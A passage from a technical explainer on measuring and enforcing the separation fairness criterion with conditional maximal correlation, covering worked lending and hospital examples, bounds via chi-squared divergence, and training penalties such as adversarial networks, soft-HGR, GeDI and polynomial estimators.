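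The problem can still occur when the score takes more values. If the score and label are jointly normal and correlated, zero is again the only function of the score with mean zero in every stratum. The slip does not affect how Grari and colleagues train models when the label takes a few discrete values, because they fit a separate pair of functions for each value, which amounts to letting f and g depend on the label.

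Another correct approach is to use functions f(R) and g(A) that do not depend on the label, and measure their covariance within each stratum. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (2026) defines conditional independence this way. In our notation, R and A are independent given Y when the conditional covariance of f(R) and g(A) given Y is zero for all bounded functions f and g, except on strata with total probability zero. We must check the strata individually because covariances with opposite signs can cancel when averaged.

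Suppose two groups are equally large and half of each would repay. A lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group a, and 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group b. The covariance between approval and membership of group a is 0.05 among repayers and −0.05 among defaulters, so the average is zero. Demographic parity also holds, because the lender approves half of each group. The maximal correlation between approval and group is still 0.22 among repayers and among defaulters. With a function that depends on the label, we can detect this dependence by reversing the function's sign among defaulters, so that the two covariances no longer cancel.

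The functions also need to be scaled separately in each stratum. Yu gives an example with two equally common strata. In one, the first variable has variance a and the second has variance b, and in the other the variances are swapped. If a is 1, b is 9 and the correlation is 0.5 in both strata, then dividing the average covariance by the product of the square roots of the average variances gives only 0.3. Rescaling the variables within each stratum restores the 0.5.

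### Zero means separation

The measure is zero exactly when separation holds. When separation holds, R and A are independent given Y, so f(R, Y) and g(A, Y) are independent within each stratum of Y. The mean of their product is then the product of their means, which is zero.

For the other direction, Yu, Li and Chen (2017), in *Generalized Common Informations*, use indicator functions. Pick a score r, an attribute value a and a label y, each of which occurs with positive probability. Let f be 1 when R = r and Y = y, and 0 otherwise. Let g be 1 when A = a and Y = y, and 0 otherwise. After we subtract their stratum averages, the mean of their product is

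P(Y = y) · [P(R = r, A = a | Y = y) − P(R = r | Y = y) · P(A = a | Y = y)].

If this were positive, rescaling f and g to the required variance would make the supremum positive. If it were negative, replacing f by −f would do the same. So when the supremum is zero, the expression in brackets is zero for every r, a and y, which is the definition of conditional independence, R ⊥ A | Y.

Any single value of a continuous variable has probability zero, so a largest value of zero means that HGR(R, A | Y = y) is zero in all strata except possibly some with total probability zero. By Rényi's result for ordinary maximal correlation, R and A are then independent within each remaining stratum, which is separation.

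The same argument applies to the average HGR and the average chi-squared divergence. HGR and chi-squared divergence are never negative, so the average of either can be zero only if almost every stratum has a value of zero. All three summaries are therefore zero for exactly the models that satisfy separation, but they measure the size of a violation differently.

Comparing average scores within each stratum of the true label Y is not enough because, as with demographic parity, equal averages do not guarantee independence. Grari and colleagues write that the two are equivalent when Y is binary, but the equivalence requires the prediction to be binary.

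Processing a variable cannot increase conditional maximal correlation, just as it cannot increase the ordinary version. If a lender computes scores R from features X, then HGR(R, A | Y) is at most HGR(X, A | Y). The lender could therefore alter its data until the features satisfy separation, and every score computed from them would satisfy it too. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) object to the corresponding approach for demographic parity because it removes more information than is necessary for any particular model. The same objection applies when the goal is separation. For example, address may reveal group membership among repayers, but this does not affect separation if the score does not use address.

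### Demographic parity as a special case

If the conditioning variable is constant, everyone is in the same stratum. The largest value and the average are then both HGR(R, A), the condition on stratum means becomes the ordinary mean-zero condition, and the measure is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. In this sense, conditional maximal correlation extends the measure of parity to separation.

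Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, describe the criteria themselves in the same way. They call the requirement Ŷ ⊥ A | W conditional parity, where W can be any characteristic. Conditioning on nothing gives demographic parity, conditioning on the label gives equalized odds, and conditioning only on the favourable label gives equal opportunity. They argue that every claim of discrimination depends on a choice of W. For example, a woman who compares her pay with that of men in the same position implicitly allows the firm to pay other positions differently.

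Yu notes that conditioning can raise or lower maximal correlation, so extending parity does not mean strengthening it. Conditioning lowers the maximal correlation for predictor S from 0.18 to 0 and raises the largest value for predictor P from 0 to 0.223.

Ritov and colleagues illustrate the difference with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but an analysis by department found a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to more competitive departments. Predictor P shows a milder version of this reversal. It favours group b by 20 percentage points among repayers and by 16 among defaulters, but accepts both groups at the same overall rate because fewer people in group b repay.

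Conditioning also changes what the measure reveals about an outside observer. Unconditional HGR concerns how much the prediction alone reveals about the protected attribute. The conditional version concerns how much it adds for someone who already knows the label. Yu proves an inequality that connects the two:

1 − HGR(A, (R, Y))² ≥ (1 − HGR(A, Y)²) · (1 − HGR(R, A | Y)²),

where HGR(A, (R, Y)) is the maximal correlation between the attribute and the score and label together, and the last term uses the largest value.

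Among the 2,400 applicants, the maximal correlation between group and repayment is 0.30. Under S, adding the lender's decision leaves it at 0.30. Under P, adding the decision raises it to 0.36, just below the inequality's limit of 0.37. P's decisions alone reveal nothing about the group, but a credit bureau that later learns who repaid can use them to infer something about it.

### The jointly normal case

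If R, A and Y are jointly normal, conditional maximal correlation has a simple formula. Suppose R is the predicted amount, A is age and Y is the amount repaid, all rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Let the correlation be 0.8 between R and Y and 0.5 between A and Y.

Among people who repaid y, R is normal with mean 0.8y and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and A is normal with mean 0.5y and variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Their covariance is ρ(R, A) − 0.8 × 0.5. Neither the variances nor the covariance depends on y, so the correlation is the same in every stratum. For jointly normal variables, maximal correlation is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so in general

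HGR(R, A | Y) = |ρ(R, A) − ρ(R, Y) · ρ(A, Y)| / √((1 − ρ(R, Y)²) · (1 − ρ(A, Y)²)).

This is the absolute value of the partial correlation between R and A given Y. Every stratum has the same value, so the maximum over strata equals the average.

Separation requires the numerator to be zero, so ρ(R, A) must be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Darlington stated this condition in 1971. In general, it removes only linear dependence within strata, but it guarantees full separation when the variables are jointly normal.

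Demographic parity requires ρ(R, A) = 0, which gives

HGR(R, A | Y) = 0.4 / √(0.36 × 0.75) = 0.77.

The partial correlation itself is −0.77. In this example, older people repay more on average, so a score that predicts repayment but is unrelated to age must be lower for older people than for younger people who repaid the same amount.

Sufficiency requires ρ(R, A) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which gives a conditional maximal correlation of 0.43. Parity is therefore further from separation than sufficiency is, the reverse of the order for predictors P and C. For jointly normal variables, the ratio of parity's conditional maximal correlation to sufficiency's is ρ(R, Y)² / (1 − ρ(R, Y)²), so parity violates separation more whenever the score's correlation with the label exceeds about 0.71.

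The functions that reach the maximum are the standardised residuals:

f(R, Y) = (R − 0.8Y) / 0.6

g(A, Y) = (A − 0.5Y) / 0.87.

Both depend on the label. A predicted amount counts as high only if it is high for someone who repaid that much.

### What the largest value and the average hide

The choice of summary doesn't matter in the normal case, but it can matter a lot when strata differ. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients are emergencies, and each stratum is half men and half women. The hospital compares two models that flag emergencies.

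Model I flags every emergency among men and none among women. It also wrongly flags 5% of the men and 5% of the women who have no emergency. Model J flags 93% of emergencies among men and 87% among women, and wrongly flags 13% of the men and 7% of the women who have no emergency.

| | Model I | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| HGR among emergencies | 1 | 0.1 |
| HGR among other patients | 0 | 0.1 |
| Largest value | 1 | 0.1 |
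| Average | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Average chi-squared | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Model I is ten times as bad as model J by the largest value, ten times as good by the average, and equal to it by the average chi-squared. The average is badly misleading here because model I misses every woman who needs urgent care. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) measures violations of separation with conditional mutual information, which is also an average over strata and so gives little weight to a rare stratum.

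The largest value depends only on the worst stratum, so reducing a disparity in any other stratum does not change it. If model I also flagged all the other men and none of the other women, its largest value would still be 1, even though sex would then determine its decision for every patient.

The largest value also does not depend on how rare the worst stratum is. If emergencies fell from 1% of patients to one in a million, model I would still have a largest value of 1, but if they disappeared, the value would drop to 0. Yu describes this discontinuity in general: the largest value is a continuous function of the distribution as long as every label has positive probability, but it can jump when a label vanishes. Estimates of the largest value can therefore depend heavily on a few people.

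The same property is an advantage when the mix of labels changes. Yu and colleagues show that if the variables' distribution within each stratum stays the same, the largest value depends only on which labels occur. In a hospital where 10% of patients are emergencies, model I would still have a largest value of 1, but its average would rise from 0.01 to 0.1. An auditor who used the average might conclude that the model had become less fair, when only the mix of patients had changed.

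The average depends on whether the hospital considers its patients singly or in batches. *On the Duality of Additivity and Tensorization* (Beigi and Gohari, 2015) discusses a property called tensorization. If two lists of variables are made up of independent pairs, the maximal correlation between the lists is that of the most strongly correlated pair. A batch of 100 patients has a 63% chance of including at least one emergency, and model I has a maximal correlation of 1 for any batch that does. Its average is therefore 0.63 over batches and 0.01 over single patients, while its largest value is 1 in both cases.

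When the label has only two or three values, an auditor can report the maximal correlation for each label value along with the number of people who have it, as ProPublica did with false positive and false negative rates. There is then little reason to combine the results into a single number, which is more useful for training a model or when the label has too many values to list.

### Bounding the largest value by the average chi-squared

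The average chi-squared is convenient to compute, and it also limits the largest value if no stratum is too rare. Let y be the label of the worst stratum. Since chi-squared divergence is never smaller than squared maximal correlation, and the other strata cannot contribute a negative amount to the average,

P(Y = y) · HGR(R, A | Y = y)² ≤ P(Y = y) · χ²(R, A | Y = y) ≤ average χ².

Dividing by P(Y = y), which is at least as large as the smallest stratum probability, gives

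(largest HGR)² ≤ average χ² / smallest stratum probability.

For predictor P, the right-hand side is 0.041/0.45 = 0.091, so the largest value is at most 0.30, and it is actually 0.223. For both hospital models, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.01 = 1. This bound is exact for model I but gives no information about model J, since no maximal correlation exceeds 1. To guarantee a largest value of at most 0.1 when the rarest stratum contains 1% of people, the average chi-squared must be at most 0.0001.

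The average chi-squared controls the average maximal correlation much more directly. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

average HGR ≤ √(average χ²).

For predictor P, this gives an upper bound of 0.203, and the true average is 0.202. The inequality holds no matter how rare the strata are. It also holds for continuous labels, but the bound on the largest value fails for them because every stratum has probability zero. A model that predicts how much a borrower will repay can therefore have a very small average chi-squared and still depend strongly on age within a narrow range of amounts.

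## How is conditional maximal correlation estimated and reduced during training?

A lender can measure how far a finished model is from separation, but can't tell from a high value how to fix the model. One remedy is to include the measure in training as a fairness penalty. However, computing maximal correlation requires a search over functions, which would have to be repeated every time the model changes. Since 2019, researchers have found several ways to shorten or avoid this search.

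### The penalised objective

Most models learn by minimising a loss L(R, Y), such as the squared difference between score and label. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

minimise E[L(R, Y)] + λ · D(R, A | Y),

where D measures dependence within label strata and the weight λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 0 the lender gets an ordinary model. Raising λ brings the model closer to separation but usually increases its errors. The penalty needs A and Y only during training. The finished model computes R from the features X, so the lender doesn't have to ask new applicants for their race or age unless these are among the features.

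Gradient descent minimises such an objective by repeatedly changing each of the neural network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, as estimated from a small batch of training cases. The penalty must therefore be differentiable. Some estimators that work for an audit are not differentiable, such as the Randomized Dependence Coefficient, which applies random sine functions to both variables and takes the highest resulting correlation.

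The penalty's effect also depends on whether D is a maximal correlation or the square of one. Suppose a model's loss is lowest when its violation of separation, v, is 0.4, and rises by (v − 0.4)² away from that point. Adding the penalty λv² moves the minimum to v = 0.4 / (1 + λ), which is never zero. Adding λv instead moves it to v = 0.4 − λ/2, which reaches zero at λ = 0.8. Chi-squared divergence behaves like a squared maximal correlation when dependence is weak, so a chi-squared penalty tends to leave a small violation at any weight.

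### Estimating densities on a grid

Mary and colleagues avoided the search for functions by penalising chi-squared divergence, which is never smaller than squared maximal correlation. For separation, each training step works as follows:

1. Treat each person in the batch as a point with three coordinates, the score, the attribute and the label. Place a small Gaussian bump at every point. The sum of the bumps is a smooth estimate of the joint density.
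2. Evaluate this density on a grid. Each label on the grid now has its own table of scores against attribute values. Rescale each table so that its entries add up to 1.
3. Compute the chi-squared divergence of each table, using its row and column sums as the marginals.
4. Average the divergences over the labels, multiply by λ and add the result to the loss.

A small change in a score shifts its bump only slightly, so the penalty is differentiable. The bumps also let people with similar labels share a stratum, so the method can be used when the label is continuous.

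Mary and colleagues state the separation constraint in terms of the largest value over label strata, but the penalty controls the average. A model trained this way can therefore still violate separation badly in a rare stratum.

Smoothing can also make the estimate positive when separation holds, because blurring the label puts people with different labels in the same stratum. The penalty then discourages differences that separation allows. Suppose the variables are jointly normal, and the correlation is 0.8 between score and label, 0.5 between attribute and label, and 0.4 between score and attribute. Separation holds because 0.4 is the product of the other two correlations. Suppose also that each bump has a variance of 0.2 in every direction, which is about what a common rule of thumb gives for a batch of 200 people. Smoothing has the same effect as adding independent noise to all three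 variables, so it divides each correlation by 1.2. The estimated conditional maximal correlation is then 0.08 instead of 0.

The grid method is also slow. Its computation time grows with the number of grid points times the number of training cases, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of protected attributes. Giuliani and Lombardi add that the method is opaque, because the choice of grid affects the result in complicated ways and the method never computes the functions f and g explicitly, so nobody can plot them.

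### Two networks as adversaries

Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (2020), kept the search but gave it to two small neural networks. One network computes f from the score and the other computes g from the attribute. They are adversaries of the model because they try to increase the correlation that the model tries to reduce. For demographic parity, each step works as follows:

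1. Compute the scores of a batch of people and pass them through f. Pass the same people's attribute values through g.
2. Standardise both outputs so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 in the batch.
3. Average the products of the two outputs. This average is the current estimate of maximal correlation.
4. Change the parameters of f and g to raise the estimate.
5. Change the parameters of the model to lower its loss plus λ times the estimate.

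The networks keep what they have learned from one step to the next, so they only have to adjust to small changes in the model.

In a test on artificial data, a fictional insurer predicted the cost of household policies from the customer's age, the floor area and the age of the building. Floor area was largest for customers aged 40 and smaller for younger and older customers, so it had no linear correlation with age. Without a penalty, the maximal correlation between predictions and age was 0.62 and the mean squared error was 1,229. A penalty weight of 50 reduced the correlation to 0.27 and raised the error by 20%. A weight of 125 reduced the correlation to 0.05 and raised the error by 58%, and the predicted cost was then about €226 for almost every customer.

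Two networks can't represent every function, so the best correlation they could reach in the whole population is at most the true maximal correlation. A chi-squared penalty errs toward overestimating dependence instead. If it reaches zero, the variables are independent, whereas the networks' estimate can be zero even when some dependence remains.

The estimate can also be too high on a finite sample, because the optimum for a sample is 1 whenever all its values are distinct. A higher estimate therefore isn't necessarily a better one. Grari and colleagues compared three estimators on samples of 500 points with added noise and judged the highest curve, their own, to be the closest to the truth. They reasoned that a restricted set of functions can't exceed the optimum. Giuliani and Lombardi tested the same kind of networks on noisy points around a circle, where the best functions are known.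 The networks overestimated the correlation, and their learned functions did poorly on new points from the same distribution.

### Conditioning the networks on the label

The 2022 insurance-pricing paper by Grari and colleagues extends this method to separation by training a separate pair of networks for each value of the label. The pair for label y is trained only on people with that label, and its estimate has its own weight, λ(y). The penalty is the average of the weighted estimates. With a binary label there are four networks, and the two weights let a lender penalize differences between groups in false positive rates more than differences in true positive rates, or the reverse.

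The paper tested the method on 100,000 French motor insurance policies, where the label was the number of claims. Of these policies, 87.7% had no claims, 10.4% had one, and 1.9% had two or more. A penalty for demographic parity reduced disparities mainly among customers without claims, who make up most of the data. The penalty for separation brought disparities close to zero in all three claim-count strata, and did about as well as the parity penalty among customers without claims. The paper measured disparities by how far average predictions in different parts of the attribute's range lay from the overall average, so the experiment shows that the averages became nearly equal within strata, which is weaker than separation.

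This method is hard to use when strata are small. A random batch of 200 policies would contain about four with two or more claims, and a pair of networks can be fitted to produce a near-perfect correlation on almost any four points. An insurer would have to draw a separate batch from each stratum or use very large random batches.

The method also needs a label with few values. If the label is the cost of a claim, almost no two customers have the same value. The paper's experiments on claim costs covered only demographic parity. In principle, one pair of networks could take the label as a second input, but their outputs would then need to have mean zero at every value of the label, which requires estimating those means.

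An older kind of adversary, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed in 2018, does take the label as an input. The insurance paper compares it with maximal correlation. A single network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the score and the label, and the model is trained to make that prediction fail. For a continuous attribute such as age, a network trained on squared error can only learn averages. The score stops improving its predictions once the average age is the same at every score within a stratum, even if the spread of ages still depends on the score.

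### Equalized residuals

For continuous labels, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki used a different criterion, equalized residuals. It requires the prediction error to be independent of the protected attribute:

Y − Ŷ ⊥ A.

Equalized residuals involves only two variables, the error and A, so the same two networks can measure it without conditioning. But a model can satisfy it and still violate separation. Suppose Y = A + e, where e is random noise independent of A, and the model predicts Ŷ = A. The error is e, so the model satisfies equalized residuals. But the prediction equals the protected attribute, so it determines A completely even among people with the same label, and the conditional maximal correlation is 1.

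Conversely, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone satisfies separation, but its error is Y minus a constant, which depends on A because Y does. If A and e are both standard normal, the maximal correlation between the error and A is 0.71.

Equalized residuals resembles sufficiency more than separation. The prediction Ŷ = A satisfies sufficiency because learning A adds nothing once we know the prediction. Cleary's 1966 definition of test bias, a forerunner of sufficiency, was also about residuals. For jointly normal variables with A and Y correlated, a prediction can satisfy both separation and equalized residuals only if it equals the true label plus independent noise. Such predictions vary at least as much as the outcomes, whereas the most accurate predictions vary less.

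Results for equalized residuals are therefore of little use for judging separation, but they do show how the training methods compare. The 2020 paper tested several of these methods on real data. In one task, models predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with an ethnic group's share of the population as the protected attribute. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data. The last three rows are all estimates of the maximal correlation between residuals and attribute on the test data.

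| | No penalty | Two networks | Chi-squared on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.384 | 0.583 | 0.579 |
| Estimated by neural networks | 0.472 | 0.382 | 0.381 |
| Estimated by Gaussian densities | 0.244 | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Estimated by random sine functions | 0.440 | 0.222 | 0.221 |

The two penalties did equally well on this task. The choice of estimator mattered far more than the choice of penalty, since the same predictions scored 0.38, 0.15 or 0.22 depending on the estimator. A requirement such as "maximal correlation below 0.2" is therefore hard to interpret unless the estimator is specified. On census data covering about 74,000 areas, the networks did better than the chi-squared penalty. They cut their own estimate from 0.157 to 0.068 and raised the squared error from 0.274 to 0.334, while the chi-squared penalty cut the estimate only to 0.092 and raised the error to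 0.408.

### Subtracting what the label explains

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, found a way to penalise violations of separation without dividing people into strata. They started from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(R; (A, Y)) = I(R; Y) + I(R; A | Y).

The last term is conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when separation holds. It equals the difference between two unconditional terms, which are easier to estimate. When two variables are weakly dependent, their mutual information is about half their chi-squared divergence, so Lee and colleagues replaced mutual information with a related measure based on maximal correlation.

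A useful score is not weakly dependent on the label, so the approximation may be poor. But the difference between the chi-squared terms is still zero exactly under separation. To see this, write

χ²(R, (A, Y)) + 1 = Σ P(a, y) · P(r | a, y)² / P(r)

χ²(R, Y) + 1 = Σ P(y) · P(r | y)² / P(r),

where the sums run over all values of the variables. Within a stratum, P(r | y) is the average of P(r | a, y) over the people in it. The average of a square minus the square of the average is a variance, so subtracting the second line from the first gives

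χ²(R, (A, Y)) − χ²(R, Y) = Σ P(y) · Var[P(r | A, y) | Y = y] / P(r).

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if separation holds, meaning that in every stratum, each score is equally likely at every value of the attribute.

The average chi-squared divergence within strata has the same form, except that it divides by P(r | y) instead of P(r). The same models therefore satisfy separation under both measures, but the measured size of a violation differs. For predictor P, which satisfies demographic parity, the difference is 0.318 − 0.289 = 0.029, and the average within strata is 0.041.

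### Soft-HGR

To estimate each term, Lee and colleagues used soft-HGR, a variant of maximal correlation that is easier to train. For one pair of functions with mean zero, it is the largest possible value of

E[f(U) · g(V)] − ½ · Var(f(U)) · Var(g(V)).

The functions don't need to be standardised, because the second term stops them from growing without limit. If f(U) and g(V) have correlation ρ and the product of their standard deviations is s, the expression equals sρ − s²/2, which is largest at s = ρ, where it equals ρ²/2. Soft-HGR with one pair of functions is therefore half the squared maximal correlation. With k pairs it is half the sum of the k largest squared singular values, not counting the trivial 1, and with enough pairs it is half the chi-squared divergence.

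The penalty for separation is

λ · [soft-HGR(features, (A, Y)) − soft-HGR(features, Y)].

The "features" are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the prediction. If the features satisfy separation, so does the prediction, though the prediction can satisfy it even when the features don't. Training alternates between updating the networks for f and g in both terms to improve their estimates and updating the model to lower its loss plus the penalty.

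Each of the two estimates comes from a search. If the search for the subtracted estimate is more successful than the search for the other, the penalty will be too small or even negative.

For data with few distinct values, Lee and colleagues computed the best features exactly from the eigenvectors of a matrix, instead of using gradient descent. On the COMPAS and Adult datasets, this method greatly reduced the gap in true positive rates between groups compared with ordinary logistic regression, at similar accuracy. This comparison tests only equal opportunity, because it leaves out false positive rates.

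### What a single pair of functions misses

With only one pair of functions, the penalty can be zero even when separation fails. Suppose groups a and b are equally large, and half of the applicants in each would repay a loan. A lender correctly predicts who will repay 90% of the time in both groups. It gives a score of 3 or 4 to applicants it expects to repay and 1 or 2 to the others. Within each pair of scores, it gives the higher one to 75% of applicants from group b and 25% of those from group a.

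The forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with repayment, and whether the score is even has a correlation of 0.5 with group. These two relationships are independent, so the maximal correlation between the score and the pair (A, Y) is the larger of the two, 0.8. The maximal correlation between the score and Y alone is also 0.8, so the difference is zero, even though the maximal correlation between score and group is 0.5 within each stratum.

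A second pair of functions would detect the violation, and with all pairs the difference between the chi-squared terms is 1.05 − 0.64 = 0.41. The problem is most likely when a model predicts well, because its predictions are then most strongly related to the label, and a single pair of functions will capture only that relationship. Lee and colleagues used networks with a single output, and therefore only one pair, in their experiments with continuous data.

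### Results on Communities and Crime

Lee and colleagues tested the soft-HGR penalty on the same communities as the crime task above. The model predicted each community's crime rate from 121 other statistics, and the protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents. They trained on 1,794 communities, tested on 200, and compared their method with Mary and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, using the same network design for both.

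The soft-HGR penalty was about five times faster than the grid, taking seconds per iteration rather than just under a minute. Its fairness advantage is not well supported. At a given level of error, it did modestly better than the chi-squared penalty on conditional mutual information but no better on the largest maximal correlation over strata.

They also considered a case where a developer knows the protected attribute of only a few people. They trained a model on all the training data with no penalty, then ran five more steps of gradient descent with the penalty on just ten communities. Here soft-HGR gave better combinations of error and fairness on both metrics, and the models trained with the chi-squared penalty were still far from their original accuracy. Ten communities are very few for estimating any kind of dependence, so this result may not carry over to other data.

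### Generalized Disparate Impact

By 2023 there were two established ways to train with maximal correlation, density estimation and adversarial networks. *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) criticised both, partly because of how they restrict the functions f and g. Every estimator must restrict these functions, but these methods do so through technical details whose effects are hard to interpret, such as the width of the bumps in the density estimate or the design of the networks.

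They also objected that maximal correlation picks up any dependence, including a difference in spread when the averages are equal, which may have an innocent explanation, and that it doesn't depend on scale. If one model recommends salaries that rise by €1,000 with each decade of age, and another shrinks all these differences to €10, the two have the same maximal correlation with age, though most employees would consider the second much fairer.

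Their alternative, Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), measures how strongly the average prediction varies with the attribute. The user chooses a few functions of the attribute, such as age, age squared and age cubed. The method fits the predictions to these functions by least squares, after subtracting all the means, and adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. With age alone, GeDI is the absolute slope of a straight line:

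GeDI = |Cov(A, R)| / Var(A).

In the salary example, it is €100 per year of age for the first model and €1 for the second. For a binary attribute coded 0 and 1, it is the gap between the two groups' average predictions. A user can also restrict only some kinds of dependence, for example by limiting just the linear term.

GeDI is easy to explain, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. But it depends on the units. Recording age in months instead of years divides the slope by 12 and, when GeDI includes several powers of age, also changes their relative weight. And because GeDI uses only averages, it would be zero for the ages and scores that fill a disc.

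Giuliani (2025), in *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning*, shows that the two measures are closely related. If GeDI is allowed to recode the prediction as well, and recoding leaves both standard deviations unchanged, GeDI equals maximal correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the prediction and divided by that of the attribute. (The thesis prints this ratio upside down, but its definitions imply this version.)

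### Polynomials instead of networks

In 2025, Giuliani and Lombardi applied the same idea of user-chosen functions to maximal correlation itself. They restrict f and g to polynomials whose degrees the user sets. For two variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared difference is 2 − 2ρ, so the most correlated polynomials are also the two with the smallest mean squared difference. A standard optimisation routine finds their coefficients. A training step then updates the model to reduce the correlation between these two polynomials, and the next search starts from the previous coefficients.

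Raising the polynomial's degree never lowers the estimate, so a user can raise it until the estimate stops growing. On three standard datasets, this happened at a degree of about 3. The coefficients also show the form of the dependence. For instance, a large coefficient on the squared term means that the dependence is roughly quadratic. The polynomial estimate is also deterministic, so it was identical across 30 random seeds in one comparison, while the estimate from neural networks fluctuated strongly.

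Low-degree polynomials miss abrupt or rapidly oscillating patterns. In tests on artificial data, estimates from degree-5 polynomials came close to the true value except when one variable was the sine of the other's square. They would also have trouble with a lender that gives a score of zero to everyone over 90, because a smooth curve can't easily single out a group that makes up only one applicant in a thousand.

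A faster version recodes only one of the two variables, which reduces the search to ordinary least squares. It recodes each variable in turn and keeps the higher correlation. It compares averages, so it gives zero for the disc, and in the tests it failed on data arranged in a circle.

Giuliani and Lombardi used these estimators to train neural networks under a limit τ on maximal correlation. Their penalty is

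λ · max(0, HGR(R, A) − τ),

which is zero as long as the model respects the limit. The training procedure raises λ automatically while the model exceeds it, so the user chooses a level of fairness instead of a weight. The table shows the results for three tasks: predicting child poverty with income as the protected attribute (Census), violent crime with the percentage of White residents (Communities), and high income with age (Adult). Accuracy is the share of variance explained in the first two tasks. In Adult it is the chance that a random high earner gets a higher score than a random low earner.

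| Task and limit | Penalty | Accuracy, new data | HGR, training data | HGR, new data | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 0.4 | None | 0.69 | – | – | 32 |
| | Two polynomials | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 70 |
| | One polynomial | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 38 |
| | Neural networks | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 88 |
| Communities, 0.3 | None | 0.52 | – | – | 6 |
| | Two polynomials | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 39 |
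| | One polynomial | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 12 |
| | Neural networks | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 60 |
| Adult, 0.2 | None | 0.91 | – | – | 15 |
| | Two polynomials | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 57 |
| | One polynomial | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 22 |
| | Neural networks | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 73 |

Each penalty's HGR comes from its own estimator, so these columns don't show which model is fairest. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three penalties, and the polynomials' clearest advantage was speed. On Communities, the smallest dataset, every model stayed within the limit in training but exceeded it on new data, so meeting the limit in training doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it for the people it is later applied to.

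All these experiments concern demographic parity. This explains why accuracy fell so far on Census, where the protected attribute, income, is closely related to the outcome, child poverty. Separation would let predictions vary with income to the extent that child poverty does.

Giuliani's thesis notes that the polynomial estimators handle only two variables, and leaves conditional correlation to future work. If the label has few values, one can simply fit a pair of polynomials in each stratum, as the insurance paper does with networks. For a continuous label, one could use polynomials in (R, Y) and (A, Y) and subtract from each the part that a polynomial in Y predicts. In the jointly normal case, polynomials of degree 1 would be enough and would give the absolute partial correlation. In other cases, what remains of both polynomials may still vary with the label, and the penalty can then be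 positive even for a model that satisfies separation.

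## Do other measures of conditional dependence work better?

Most ways of training with maximal correlation work only with a single protected attribute and a label with few values. Researchers have proposed several other measures of conditional dependence as fairness penalties. Some are much simpler when all variables are discrete, and others handle several attributes at once. A few measure something weaker than separation.

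### Conditional mutual information from counts

Conditional mutual information compares the predictions for each group in a label stratum with the predictions for the whole stratum:

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = Σ P(Y = y) · P(A = a | Y = y) · KL(y, a),

where the sum runs over all labels and groups. KL(y, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(r) · log(p(r) / q(r)), in which p(r) is the share of people in group a with label y who receive prediction r, and q(r) is the share in the whole stratum. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the sum is zero exactly when separation holds.

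If the label, attribute and prediction are discrete, an analyst can compute this from counts. Predictor P, which satisfies demographic parity, approves 70% of repayers in group a, 90% in group b and 76.7% overall. With natural logarithms, the divergences from the overall rate are 0.012 for group a and 0.060 for group b. Group a has two thirds of the repayers, so the weighted average among repayers is 0.028. The corresponding value among defaulters is 0.018, and the weighted average across repayers and defaulters is 0.022. This is about half of P's average chi-squared divergence, 0.041, as expected when dependence is weak.

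Counts of yes-or-no decisions are not differentiable, so gradient descent can't use them. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) therefore uses fractional counts. If the model gives an applicant a 0.7 probability of repaying, the applicant counts as 0.7 of an approval and 0.3 of a refusal. At each training step, the method sorts a batch by label, averages each group's predicted probabilities within each stratum, and puts these averages into the formula. It then divides the loss and the penalty each by the size of its own gradient, so that neither dominates because of its scale, and combines them with weights 1 − λ and λ.

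Fractional counts weaken the criterion for scores because, with a binary label, the penalty depends only on each group's average score within each stratum. Suppose every repayer in group a scores 0.6, while half of those in group b score 0.9 and half score 0.3. The averages are equal, so the penalty is zero. A lender would satisfy equalized odds if it approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score. But if it approved everyone who scored above 0.5, it would accept all the repayers in group a and only half of those in group b.

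### What the guarantee covers

An estimate from n people is too high on average. If there are K possible predictions, L labels and M groups, the excess is approximately

L · (K − 1) · (M − 1) / (2n).

When all three variables are binary, this is 1/n, or about 0.004 for a batch of 256. The estimate also fluctuates around its average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the constant depends on how rare the rarest combination of prediction, group and label is. The proof covers only whole counts, though the paper suggests without proof that fractional counts behave similarly.

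The excess grows quickly with the number of categories. One of the paper's experiments has 20 labels, 20 possible predictions and nine groups, so the formula gives an excess of 1,520/n. Even with all 2,576 people in that dataset, the excess is 0.59, and the true value can't exceed log 9, or about 2.2. Fractional counts are less noisy, so the actual excess is probably smaller. A larger version of the dataset has 575,989 people, which reduces the formula's result to 0.003.

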